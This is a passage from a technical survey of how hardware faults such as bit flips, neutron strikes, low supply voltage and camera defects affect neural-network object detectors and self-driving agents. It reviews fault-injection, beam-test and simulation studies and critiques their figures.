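Whether normalisation helps depends on the network. Li and colleagues found that in AlexNet and CaffeNet, two older classifiers that normalise their early layers, faults in later layers were more likely to change the output. In NiN, a classifier without such normalisation, it made little difference which layer had the fault. In robot software, however, *CREATE* (2026) found that errors strongly skewed the normalised values in the network that plans a task but left those in the network that controls movement fairly steady.

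### Three detectors, 50,000 flips

Qutub and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of bit flips in object detectors. They tested YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, which find and classify objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN. All three processed 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO. YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN also processed 1,000 road scenes from KITTI, and YOLOv3 another 1,000 from Lyft. All calculations used 32-bit floating point. In each run on an image, the researchers flipped one random bit in a convolutional layer. They did this 50,000 times for activations and 50,000 times for weights.

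Flips in activations silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in weights corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%. Nearly all the harmful weight flips were in the highest exponent bit. If flipping that bit always corrupted the image and flipping any other bit never did, the rate would be 1 in 32, or 3.1%. The harmful activation flips were in the three highest exponent bits. Infinity or NaN appeared in about 0.9% of YOLOv3 runs with flipped activations and in at most about 0.1% of runs in every other case.

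Bit flips in the weights of YOLOv3 lowered its average precision (AP50) on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4%, although they corrupted only 3.2% of the images. In every 1,000 images, the 32 corrupted ones gained an average of 59 false objects each, or roughly 1,900 in total. AP ranks boxes by confidence, and these false boxes had a confidence close to 1, so they ranked above most correct ones. The drop was largest for rare classes, which AP weights the same as common ones.

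With Faster R-CNN, AP instead understated the damage to individual images. AP changed by at most about 0.8 points, because this detector produced no additional false objects on average. But in the corrupted images, the detector lost 10% to 33% of the objects it had found before. On KITTI, flips in activations changed AP by less than 0.1 points, yet 0.7% of the images lost about a third of their correct detections. AP pools all images, so it correctly reflects that few objects are missing from the test set as a whole.

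Qutub and colleagues call their image-based alternative IVMOD (image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection). It separately reports runs with infinity or NaN values. To decide which boxes are correct, software finds the best overall match between detections and true objects in each image, regardless of confidence. Qutub and colleagues acknowledge that an image also counts as corrupted if the flip removes a false detection or reveals a missed object.

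Because IVMOD ignores how bad the damage is, they report severity separately. The table gives averages over the silently corrupted images.

| Detector and images | Flip in an activation: false objects added, correct detections lost | Flip in a weight: false objects added, correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333, 42% | 198, 23% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36, 41% | 59, 22% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174, 47% | 145, 21% |
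| RetinaNet, COCO | 33, 16% | 7, 4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0, 25% | 0, 10% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0, 33% | 0, 30% |

A single bit flip added, on average, well over 100 false objects to YOLOv3's detections on the COCO and Lyft datasets. For some detectors and bit positions, about 90% of the correct detections disappeared.

The number of false objects doesn't reliably indicate how much of the image they cover. After bit flips in weights, the 59 false objects on KITTI covered 81% of the image, while the 198 on COCO covered 40%. Qutub and colleagues therefore also measure the area that false boxes cover and the area that missing boxes leave empty. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, flips in weights emptied 86% of the area that had been inside boxes, although the network lost only 30% of its correct detections. These two figures are hard to reconcile because the average box size hardly changed, which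 suggests that the lost objects were not mostly large, nearby ones.

These tests removed each flip after one image. Qutub and colleagues tested permanent faults by running YOLOv3 on a Lyft video of 126 frames with a single exponent bit stuck at 1, and repeated this for 1,000 bits in activations and 1,000 in weights. They counted a ghost object as persistent if it covered roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 frames, or half a second of video. Rescaled to cover all 32 bits of each number, the rates of persistent ghosts were 1.8% for faults in activations and 3% for faults in weights. If the stuck bit was the highest exponent bit of a weight, the probability was 96%, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average. This one bit accounts for nearly all of the 3% rate for weights, since 96% divided by 32 is 3%. Software that tracks objects over time would discard a ghost that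 lasts one frame, but it would not discard these persistent ones.

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, also found that only exponent bits were dangerous. They forced bits to fixed values in the weights of Tiny YOLO, a small detector, and of a classifier for handwritten digits. About 9,600 random faults per layer are enough to estimate the share of harmful ones to within one percentage point, however many weights the layer has. But the detector test used only seven images, and the one-point margin does not account for which images were chosen. For a picture of several horses, in which the damaged network detected one sheep, harmful faults in the first layer were about 10% more common than for the other images, so a different set of seven might have given a noticeably different result.

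### Flips and ordinary mistakes

Networks also make mistakes on fault-free hardware, much more often than hardware fails. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) examined whether mistakes caused by bit flips are more dangerous than these ordinary ones. They tested 30 image classifiers: 12 on ImageNet, 13 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 5 on German traffic signs. For each classifier, they ran 3,000 trials on images it got right and 3,000 on images it got wrong, flipping one random bit in a layer's output each time. Between 96% and 99% of the flips did not change the answer.

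For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, they sorted the classes by how a self-driving car should react. Confusing a bus with a cab is not safety-critical, because the car brakes for either. Confusing a bus with an albatross is. Mistaking a flower for a boy doesn't count as critical, since it only makes the car overcautious. (A car behind might disagree if the braking is sudden.)

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
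| Images misclassified without a fault | 20 to 35% | 20 to 30% |
| Safety-critical share of these mistakes | about 20% | under 10% |
| Flips that change the answer | 1 to 2% | 1 to 4% |
| Safety-critical share of these changes | 37% | 26% |

Mistakes caused by bit flips were 2.3 times as likely to be safety-critical as ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-100, and 4.1 times as likely on ImageNet. Classifiers ordinarily tend to confuse things that look alike, and these ones mistook a baby for a girl or an apple for a pear. With flipped bits, they labeled a baby as a snail and a man as a mushroom. About 30% of the ImageNet test images show something from the critical classes, so a fault that replaced the answer with a random label would cause a safety-critical mistake in somewhat under 30% of cases, which is close to the measured 26%.

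Laskar and colleagues conclude that networks in safety-critical systems probably need protection from flips. But the ratios of 2.3 and 4.1 apply only once a mistake has happened. On CIFAR-100, networks make safety-critical mistakes on 4 to 7% of images without any flip, while a flip leads to a safety-critical change in 0.4 to 0.7% of cases. Even if a flip occurred in every image, ordinary safety-critical mistakes would be about ten times as common as those caused by flips. The case for protection is stronger where a fault persists, since a stuck weight can cause the same mistake in every frame.

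### Transformers and shorter numbers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and a step called attention calculates how much each patch should influence the others. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023), Xue, Liu and colleagues pointed out that this design has more steps that are fragile under bit flips than a typical convolutional network does. One is softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, so if a bit flip makes one score huge, that score takes almost the entire total.

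*Global Clipper* (2024) injected bit flips, singly and in groups of ten, into the transformer detectors DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR and into convolutional detectors, and found that the transformers were generally more resilient. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) measured how many flips three vision transformers could tolerate at each bit position before accuracy dropped, and found that flips in the lowest bits hardly mattered.

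Attention alone does not make a network robust to bit flips. *RangeGuard* (2026) compared the convolutional classifier ResNet-50 with two transformer language models, which lost accuracy at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower. With an average of 1.5 flips per test, all in the highest exponent bit, the smaller language model dropped almost to random guessing in 10 out of 100 tests. Language models are much larger and perform far more calculations per answer, so these results don't settle whether vision transformers resist flips. Still, a claim that a transformer resists them needs a test of that particular network.

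Shorter number formats generally withstand flips better if they also have a smaller range. Li and colleagues report that a flip changed NiN's answer in 1.62% of cases with 32-bit floating point and 0.28% with the 16-bit version, which has five exponent bits instead of eight. Flipping the highest of the five turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is bad but 33 orders of magnitude less so. Range matters more than length. Among 32-bit formats, one with 21 bits before the binary point and 10 after it silently corrupted results 260 times as often as one with 5 before and 26 after. (Li and colleagues' summary calls these two formats floating-point, but their list of formats suggests that they are fixed-point.)

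BF16, another 16-bit format, keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has fewer fraction bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) ranked formats by how well language models recover from flips, with integers first, followed by 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and BF16. A random flip is twice as likely to hit the highest exponent bit in BF16 as in the 32-bit format, because each number has half as many bits. But a network stored in BF16 also takes up half as much memory, so if every bit has the same chance of flipping, the two formats have the same number of flips in the highest exponent bit on average.

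At the extreme, each weight can be a single bit. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) found that floating-point networks dropped to random guessing when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, whereas networks with 1-bit weights remained usable up to about one in 1,000. These 1-bit networks may be slightly less accurate when there are no faults. Their robustness applies to scattered flips in weights, but in experiments by Zahid and colleagues, one stuck channel lowered a 1-bit network's accuracy by 34 points. The reason is that limiting the size of each number does not help when a broken unit gets a whole channel wrong.

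### Simulated flips and real faults

All these percentages assume that a flip has already happened. The flip rate depends on the chip, the amount of memory and the surrounding radiation, and researchers have to measure it on real hardware. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips. Ruospo and colleagues note that injecting faults into memory is relevant only if this protection is absent, although it can fail when several flips happen at once.

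It is also uncertain whether single flips are a good model of real faults. Laskar and colleagues justify using them by citing earlier studies in which multiple flips spread through programs in much the same way. *UniCASE* (2026) assumes that flips in neighbouring memory bits are rare, so pairs make up 2% of its injected faults and triples 1%. For defects in a GPU's circuits, however, Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips accounted for only a minority of the corrupted values. For this reason, *LLM-PRISM* injects error patterns taken from simulations of the chip's circuits instead of random flips.

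Ruospo and colleagues argue that such patterns depend on the chip and on how it schedules the work, so results from one system don't carry over to another. Multiple flips, by contrast, can be combined in practically endless ways, and nobody knows which selection is representative.

Flipping bits in weights and activations cannot reproduce every hardware fault. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) gives the example of a flip in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The chip then executes the wrong part of the program, even if every weight in memory is correct.

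## Physical tests of chips: neutron beams and low supply voltage

To measure how often bits flip, engineers put real chips in particle beams. They also lower the supply voltage until errors appear.

### How a neutron flips a bit

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and release neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge, so it usually passes through a car roof or a chip. Occasionally it hits the nucleus of a silicon atom, producing charged fragments that knock electrons loose along their path. If enough of this charge collects at a transistor, the transistor briefly switches. This can flip the stored bit in a memory cell. In a logic circuit, it causes a current spike, which does harm only if the circuit stores the result at that moment. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and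 Sentieys, 2022) explains that these faults are usually soft errors.

About 13 high-energy neutrons per hour cross each square centimetre at sea level, so a single chip may run for centuries without an error. ChipIR, a British test facility, produces neutrons with a similar range of energies, but at about 3.5 million per square centimetre per second, or 12.6 billion per hour. This is about 970 million times the natural rate, or nearly nine orders of magnitude, although researchers who test there describe it as about eight. One hour in the beam therefore delivers as many of these neutrons as about 110,000 years at sea level.

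A neutron-beam test only works if the errors stay independent. If two neutrons often disturbed the same run of a program, the test would record failures that almost never happen outdoors. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and Sentieys therefore kept the error rate below one per 2,000 runs.

### From errors to a failure rate

A chip's sensitivity, or cross-section, is the number of errors divided by the number of neutrons per square centimetre. It is an area, which can be pictured as the size of the target a neutron must hit to cause an error. Multiplying the cross-section by the natural neutron flux gives the error rate, which engineers usually state as errors per billion hours.

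Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, tested a spiking network, whose units exchange brief pulses, on a reprogrammable chip. The network recognised handwritten digits. In 7 hours and 10 minutes, the beam flipped 492 bits in the memory that holds the weights:

```
492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm²)  =  4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm² × 13 neutrons per cm² per hour
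    =  5.4 × 10⁻⁸ flips per hour
    =  54 flips per billion hours
```

A bit flip does not necessarily make the network fail. The network used only 10,240 of the 262,144 bits in that memory, so about 2 of the 54 flips would hit a bit it used.

At the same sensitivity, a larger detector with 25 million 32-bit weights (800 million bits) would have roughly 165,000 flips per billion hours, or one every 6,000 hours. If a million cars each drove for one hour a day, about 165 of them would have a flipped weight on any given day. Qutub and colleagues found that 1.5% to 4.2% of such flips silently corrupted the detector's output for the test image, which would affect two to seven cars a day. This estimate assumes that every car's memory is as sensitive as the memory tested and has no error correction. Large networks mostly keep their weights in DRAM, a different type of memory, so the true number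 could be very different.

According to *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023), the flux at high altitude can be 500 times that at sea level. At that flux, the 54 flips would become 27,000.

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and Sentieys calculated an actual failure rate for GAP8, a low-power processor for small devices. Averaged over five programs, its combined sensitivity to crashes and wrong outputs was 1.34 × 10⁻⁹ cm², or 17 failures per billion hours. They give the time between failures as 66.6 million hours, but it works out to about 57 million from their numbers. A million of these devices would have a failure about every 57 hours. One of the five programs, a small digit-recognition network, had 3.2 times the average rate of silent errors, but 96% of those errors left the recognised digit unchanged.

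Beam tests can also reveal faults that simulations miss. In six longer runs of about four hours each, Nijsink and colleagues twice saw accuracy drop suddenly and steeply. Their simulation, which flipped weights at the rate measured in the beam, produced only a gradual decline. They suspect that the sudden drops came from another part of the chip.

### Object detectors in the beam

The most detailed comparison of beam tests and fault injection for vision networks comes from Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The older one, a Tesla K40, ran the detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet. The newer one, a Tesla V100, ran YOLOv3 in 16-bit and 32-bit versions. Each network spent at least 24 effective hours in the beam at ChipIR or at Los Alamos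 in the United States. At ChipIR's flux, 24 hours equals 2.7 million years at sea level, so the paper's total of "more than 380,000 years" for all the tests is very cautious. (Its introduction gives the acceleration as 8×, evidently a misprint for eight orders of magnitude.)

They call a silent error tolerable if it changes the network's raw output but every object is still detected and classified correctly, and critical if it changes a detection or a class.

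| Network | Memory error correction | Critical share of silent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv1 | Off | 8% |
| YOLOv1 | On | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | Off | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | On | 25% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit | On | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit | On | 27% |

Error correction repairs single bit flips in memory, many of which the network would have tolerated anyway. It does not cover the arithmetic and scheduling circuits, so a larger share of the remaining errors is critical.

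However, the published figures are not quite consistent. According to the paper, correction made YOLOv1's rate of silent errors "21% less". Out of every 100 errors, 79 would then remain, and 61% of those, or 48, would be critical, six times the original 8. Error correction is very unlikely to cause that. If the rate instead fell *to* 21% of its original value, there would be 13 critical errors, and the same reading for Faster R-CNN gives 3 instead of 5. These results fit the paper's explanation much better.

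Silent errors were more than ten times as frequent in Faster R-CNN and ResNet as in YOLO, because the larger networks use more of the chip. To protect business-sensitive information, the researchers published only relative rates, so readers cannot work out how often any of these networks would fail in a car.

### The shape of a corrupted result

Between 70% and 86% of the operations in these networks are matrix multiplications, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also ran matrix multiplication alone in the beam and examined the wrong results. They sorted them into four shapes:

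- Single: one wrong number in the output matrix.
- Line: several wrong numbers in one row or column.
- Square: at least four wrong numbers spread over a rectangle.
- Random: wrong numbers scattered over the matrix.

In most cases, one neutron corrupted several numbers. A GPU divides a large matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of circuits. If a neutron disturbs the scheduler, which decides what those circuits do next, much of a tile can be wrong. In a convolutional layer, the rows of the output matrix typically correspond to channels and the columns to positions in the image. A square error, which spans several rows and columns, then damages several neighbouring positions in several channels. Later layers are less likely to average away this damage than a single wrong number.

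Flipping a single bit in an instruction's result never reproduced this. In the matrix multiplication, it always led to exactly one wrong number. The researchers therefore also injected three cruder faults. One, which their injection program already offered, replaces a result with a random number. The other two, which they added, replace the results of a whole *warp* (a group of 32 threads that a GPU runs together), one with random numbers and the other with zeros.

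Injecting a mixture of all four fault types into YOLOv3 produced about as large a share of critical errors as the beam did. Single flips alone produced far too few critical errors. The mixture's rate was 3.53 times as high as theirs for the 16-bit network and 8.66 times as high for the 32-bit one. Random numbers in a whole warp produced too many, at nearly twice the mixture's rate.

The close match with the beam results is partly due to chance or to the researchers' choices. They injected the same number of faults of each kind, although neutrons may not cause the four kinds equally often. They also used only pedestrian-dataset images on which the beam had already caused critical errors, and faults may cause errors more easily on those images than on others. Single-flip injection probably understates the danger on GPUs, but the factor of 8.66 may not apply elsewhere.

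*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), by Hari, Rech and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, shows how an estimate can also be too high. They first ran single instructions repeatedly on a K40 in the neutron beam to see how a neutron changes an instruction's result. Then they injected those changes into 18 scientific programs more than 115,000 times to see how often the final output was wrong. Multiplying the results of the two steps gives an estimated rate of silent errors for each program. For the four programs they also ran in the beam, the estimates agreed with the measurements within the statistical uncertainty.

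When they skipped the second step and assumed that every wrong instruction spoils the output, the estimated rate was more than ten times too high for six programs. When they skipped the first step and injected only simple flips, they ranked the programs' vulnerability differently. These findings are consistent with the YOLOv3 result, because single flips understate how bad an error is once it happens, while ignoring masking overstates how often an error reaches the output.

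Hari and colleagues found at least two wrong bits in every corrupted result they recorded from the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which performs most of a neural network's arithmetic. However, they used only one GPU and roughly fifteen hours of beam time. For one of the other instructions, the true error rate could be anywhere from 69% below to 261% above the measured one.

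### Why graphics processors crash

GPUs running neural networks crash more often than they silently give wrong answers. In the tests of Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, crashes and hangs outnumbered silent errors for every network, and Faster R-CNN and ResNet crashed up to five times as often as YOLO. The earlier *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues, 2021) traced the causes of crashes and found that, for YOLOv3 on the K40, they were 5.1 times as common as silent errors even without error correction.

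After each crash, the team read the last error message from the GPU's software. Without error correction, most crashes happened because the program tried to access an invalid memory address. Programs store addresses in the same memory as other numbers, so a flipped bit can make an address invalid. Error correction reduced these crashes by up to 92% on the K40 and 98% on the newer chips.

But it also introduced a new kind of crash. When the circuit finds two flipped bits in the same word, it cannot repair them and stops the program. On average, silent errors were more common than crashes with correction off, and crashes were more common with it on. (The increase in crashes on the newer chips, up to 13.7-fold, is probably exaggerated. Their main memory sits on the chip and was in the beam, and with correction off the researchers kept three copies of everything in it.)

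The other frequent causes were failed launches and system crashes. The main processor launches each piece of work on the GPU separately, and a corrupted parameter can make a launch fail. YOLOv3 has more than 100 layers with several launches each, so there are many launches that a fault could stop. System crashes left no message, and their cause is unknown. Hari and colleagues likewise traced most of their crashes to circuits that coordinate the GPU with the main processor, not to those that calculate.

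Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues point out that a car's GPU has to process 40 frames per second, so a one-second restart after a crash loses 40 frames.

### Small vision computers

Most tests of small vision computers use protons or heavier particles, which are common in space. The failure rates measured in these tests do not convert directly to rates on the ground, but the tests show how such a computer fails.

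In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) used a proton beam to test a small board running Linux and an image classifier. The board classified images in blocks of 100, drawn from a fixed set of ten. The work stopped seven times. Restarting the program was enough in two cases, four required a reboot or reset of the board, and in one the board recovered only after the team had switched off both the beam and the power.

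Twice the classifier kept running but gave wrong answers. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images shows a bird. Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log contained no related message, and the power readings were normal. A memory test just before the block had passed, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory.

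The wrong answers rule out some explanations. The classifier was not stuck on an old image, because no image would have given "bird". The output had not frozen either, or it would have kept giving the last correct answer, "dog". If all the scores had been set to zero, the software would have picked the first class, "airplane". Something changed between two images and stayed wrong for 39 images. It might have stayed wrong for much longer if the program had not reloaded the network at the end of the block. It is unclear whether reloading helped, because the next block failed to start.

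All nine events happened when the beam was wide enough to cover the memory chip next to the processor, and none happened when a narrower beam was aimed at the processor. The memory chip is therefore a possible cause, especially as it had no error correction. But Memon and colleagues ran the narrow-beam tests first, so the board had already absorbed radiation when the wide-beam tests began. They used only one board and do not claim to know the cause.

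NASA has tested two generations of an accelerator card made by EdgeCortix. NASA (2024) ran the detector YOLOv5 on the first, SAKURA-I, in a proton beam. NASA tested the second, SAKURA-II, with heavy ions and saw no permanent damage. The most common problem was an interrupted connection between the card and the host computer, and some detections had a changed confidence score.

*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision transformers on a small Google accelerator in a neutron beam. The internal size of the attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, had a negligible effect on reliability. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) tested a larger Google chip, made for data centres, in a proton beam. Uncorrectable memory errors halted those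 tests, much as they did on the GPUs.

### Memory at low voltage

A partial power failure can leave a chip running on too little voltage. Most of the memory inside a processor is SRAM, in which each cell stores a bit using two tiny amplifiers, each keeping the other's output steady. The cells differ slightly, so the weakest fail first as the voltage falls, either because reading them flips the bit or because their signal is too faint for the reading circuit to detect in time. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) counts a cell as failed if it returns a 1 after the chip writes a 0, or the reverse.

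Researchers lower the supply voltage on purpose, mainly to save energy. The most widely used measurements come from a 14-nanometre neural-network chip. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports the average error rate across 32 of the chip's memory blocks, about a million bits in total. The error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops below the lowest level at which every cell works. *NeuralFuse* (2023) cites the result that at 17% below that minimum, about 1% of the bits are wrong and each memory access uses about 30% less energy.

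At a rate of 1%, about 10,000 bits in that memory would be wrong at the same time, and about 8% of all 8-bit weights would have at least one wrong bit. Neutrons would flip 54 bits in a billion hours in the memory that Nijsink and colleagues tested. Too little voltage can therefore cause many errors at once, unlike the single flips in most injection experiments.

How much accuracy suffers depends on the chip, the network and the voltage:

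| Test | Voltage | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *MATIC* (2017), digit recognition | 0.9 V (normal) | 90.6% |
| Same network | 0.50 V | 29.3% |
| Same network | 0.46 V | 16.0% |
| Same chip, network trained to work around the errors | 0.46 V | 84.4% |
| *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* (2019), network on a reprogrammable chip | Normal | 97.4% |
| Same network | 0.54 V, just before the chip crashes | 93.9% |
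| *MoRS* (2021), LeNet with 8-bit weights | Lowest level tested | 14% |
| LeNet with 4-bit weights | Lowest level tested | 60% |

At 0.46 V, the first network's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The network on the reprogrammable chip lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy before the chip stopped working. The chip's memory was free of errors down to 0.61 V, and the chip crashed at 0.54 V, so it ran with memory errors only within a band of 0.07 V. The voltage passes through such a band almost at once if the supply fails suddenly, but may stay there if a corroded contact or an overloaded regulator lets it sag.

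Measuring these errors takes some care because they could also corrupt the test program. *Always-On 674uW @ 4GOP/s Error Resilient Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes a chip whose test program ran from a separate memory that worked at every voltage tested. A car's vision software lacks this protection if its instructions are in the affected memory.

### Arithmetic that finishes late

Low voltage also slows the circuits that calculate. A chip with a 250 MHz clock, like the one in *MATIC*, allows 4 nanoseconds for each step. If an addition takes 3.5 nanoseconds at normal voltage and 4.5 at low voltage, the chip stores the result before it is complete.

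Adding 1 to 127 is slow for a simple adder. In binary, 01111111 + 1 makes 10000000, so the adder has to carry a 1 through seven places, from right to left. If time runs out after four places, the result is 01110000, which is 112 instead of 128. Adding 1 to 126 needs no carry and would still be correct. Timing errors therefore depend on the numbers in the image, and they tend to affect the highest bits, which are ready last and change the result most.

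Evidence for this in neural networks is weaker than for memory. *ThUnderVolt* (2018) studied timing errors in simulation, using a design modelled on Google's accelerator with 65,536 multiply-and-add units. For its largest network, it simulated the timing of only 32 of the 256 columns in detail and injected errors into the others at the same rates.

All of these experiments and simulations hold the voltage at a chosen level. In a car, the supply voltage can dip for a few milliseconds and recover. It can also drop too low for one part of a chip while another works normally, since memory and arithmetic often have separate supplies. A brief dip, much like a neutron strike, could leave a wrong weight in memory after the voltage has returned to normal.

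If the processor loses power completely, it produces no detections, and the interruption may last much longer than the power cut. The board that Memon and colleagues tested takes about a minute to start Linux, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second would deliver about 1,800 unprocessed frames.

### Cameras, cables and ageing

Nearly all of these tests were done on processors and memory. Camera sensors are also silicon chips, and the same particles can disrupt them, but there is little published work on this. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) cites a neutron test of an event-based sensor, but this type of sensor records changes in brightness instead of complete images, so the test is weak evidence about the ordinary sensors in cars.

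A neutron beam speeds up one cause of failure, neutron strikes, by a factor of nearly a billion. It leaves heat, vibration and moisture at their normal pace, so it doesn't age a connector or loosen a cable. An engineer who wants to know how a camera link behaves after ten years has to age it in another way or examine links that have been on the road that long.

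## Driving simulations: from a faulty image to a collision

Two camera faults can lower a detector's score by the same amount but cause crashes at very different rates. Suppose each makes the detector miss 30% of pedestrians. The first is noise that changes with every frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and tracking software can fill in the missed frames. The second is a crack in the lens. A crack, or a blemish on the sensor, can hide the same pedestrian frame after frame until it is too late to brake.

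Steering errors can also either disappear or build up. Take a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, driving at 50 km/h. If one bad frame turns the front wheels by 5 degrees for a thirtieth of a second, the car's heading changes by 0.9 degrees and it drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second, which the next good frames can easily correct. A lasting error of only 0.1 degrees keeps turning the car. It is 6 centimetres off course after one second but a full metre after four. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side. (A single lost frame can also have a lasting effect if it upsets the timestamps, as it did on the Mars helicopter.)

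In practice, the car might never drift that far. Each new image shows it closer to the line, so the network steers back unless the fault also spoils the correction. Testing this requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs change what its camera captures next. In an open-loop test, which feeds recorded images to the network, the next image is the same whatever the network outputs. Researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody.

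### A camera-only agent in CARLA

After testing detectors, Ceccarelli and Secci injected the same kinds of fault in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with towns, traffic and pedestrians. The driving agent (the software that controls the car) used one front camera and a speed sensor, but no lidar or radar. At each step, a program damaged the camera image and passed it to the agent's neural network, which marked five points for the car to drive through. A simple controller then set the steering, throttle and brakes to follow those points.

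The tests covered clean images and 17 fault settings, four of which represent rain, ice, dirt and condensation. In each of these 18 conditions, the car made 150 trips through a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, in three kinds of weather. A third of the trips went straight ahead, a third included one turn, and a third were longer routes with several turns. A trip succeeded if the car arrived without a collision and within the time it would need at an average of 10 km/h. The 2,700 trips add up to about 80 hours of simulated driving.

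With clean images, the car had 4 collisions, all on the longer routes, and the highest success rate. It had 5 collisions with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. These differences may be due to chance, since 4 collisions in 150 trips are compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 6.7%. For the other settings, Ceccarelli and Secci give the collisions and success rates only in a chart. The five worst settings were black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens, although the car completed some trips with these.

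This ranking differs from the one for detectors. Most scratched-lens patterns barely lowered the detectors' scores, but the one pattern tested in CARLA was among the worst faults. Missing colour and strong chromatic aberration ruined the single-camera detectors' scores but were not among the worst faults in CARLA. The agent's training images included altered colours, which may explain why it tolerated these two faults. However, the training images also included blur and noise, and both were still among the five worst faults.

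The agent still completed some of the straight trips when it received only black images. A black image is the same every time, so the network's output of five points is likely to change little from one step to the next, and the points evidently lead more or less straight ahead. If nothing is in the way, the car arrives and the trip counts as a success, even though the car would have hit a pedestrian in its path.

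With the less severe faults, most collisions happened in turns. The agent could generally still avoid the vehicle in front, even when the image was too damaged for it to plan a proper path round a corner. Some trips failed without a collision because the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again. A fault can therefore cause many failed trips but few collisions.

When Ceccarelli and Secci discuss the trips, they call the agent robust against 200 dead pixels, but a little later they cite the collisions with this fault as evidence that faults with small visual effects change an agent's decisions. Both statements could be true if there were, say, 10 collisions. That would be more than twice as many as with clean images, but 93% of the trips would still have been free of collisions, and the increase could be due to chance. The detectors' tolerance of 500 black dots doesn't show whether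 the agent tolerates 200 dead pixels, because the simulated camera has only 384 by 160 pixels. In its image, 200 dots cover 0.33% of the area, about three times the share that 500 dots cover in a KITTI image.

### Steering errors and the path driven

In *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System* (2023), Khound, Mohammed and colleagues scored the same camera faults with and without the control loop. They used a physical 1:10 scale model car that keeps between two lines on a laboratory floor. Its network turns each camera image into a steering value between −1 and 1.

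The open-loop score measures how much the steering values change when images recorded on a fault-free drive are damaged afterwards. The closed-loop score measures how far the robot's path deviates from the fault-free one when the images are damaged while it is driving. Both scores are root-mean-square deviations divided by the largest in the test, so the worst result is 1.

| Fault | Steering on recorded images (slight, medium, extreme fault) | Path driven (slight, medium, extreme fault) |
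| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | 0.22, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.32, 0.54, 0.49 |
| Rain | 0.31, 0.58, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.54, 0.53 |
| Cracked lens | 0.30, 0.19, 0.37 | 0.31, 0.42, 0.44 |
| Speckle noise | 0.78, 0.78, 0.85 | 0.35, 1.00, 0.62 |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | 0.99, 1.00, 0.97 | 0.17, 0.52, 0.46 |

The correlation between the two scores is only 0.16. Slight chromatic aberration caused nearly the largest steering errors but the smallest deviation from the path. One possible reason is that left and right errors cancel out in the robot's path but not in the steering score. Steering errors that alternate between +0.2 and −0.2 have a root mean square of 0.2, yet the robot stays roughly on course. A constant error of 0.05 has a root mean square a quarter as large, but it makes the robot drift off to one side.

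The measurements are too rough to confirm this. Khound and colleagues calculated the path from the robot's motion sensors alone. Errors build up so fast with this method that only about six seconds of driving were usable, and each closed-loop value comes from a single run. Medium speckle noise scored much worse than extreme speckle noise, which suggests chance played a large part. The researchers gave the steering score 75% of the weight in an index combining the two scores, but they would have relied more on the path with better sensors.

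### Tools for whole driving systems

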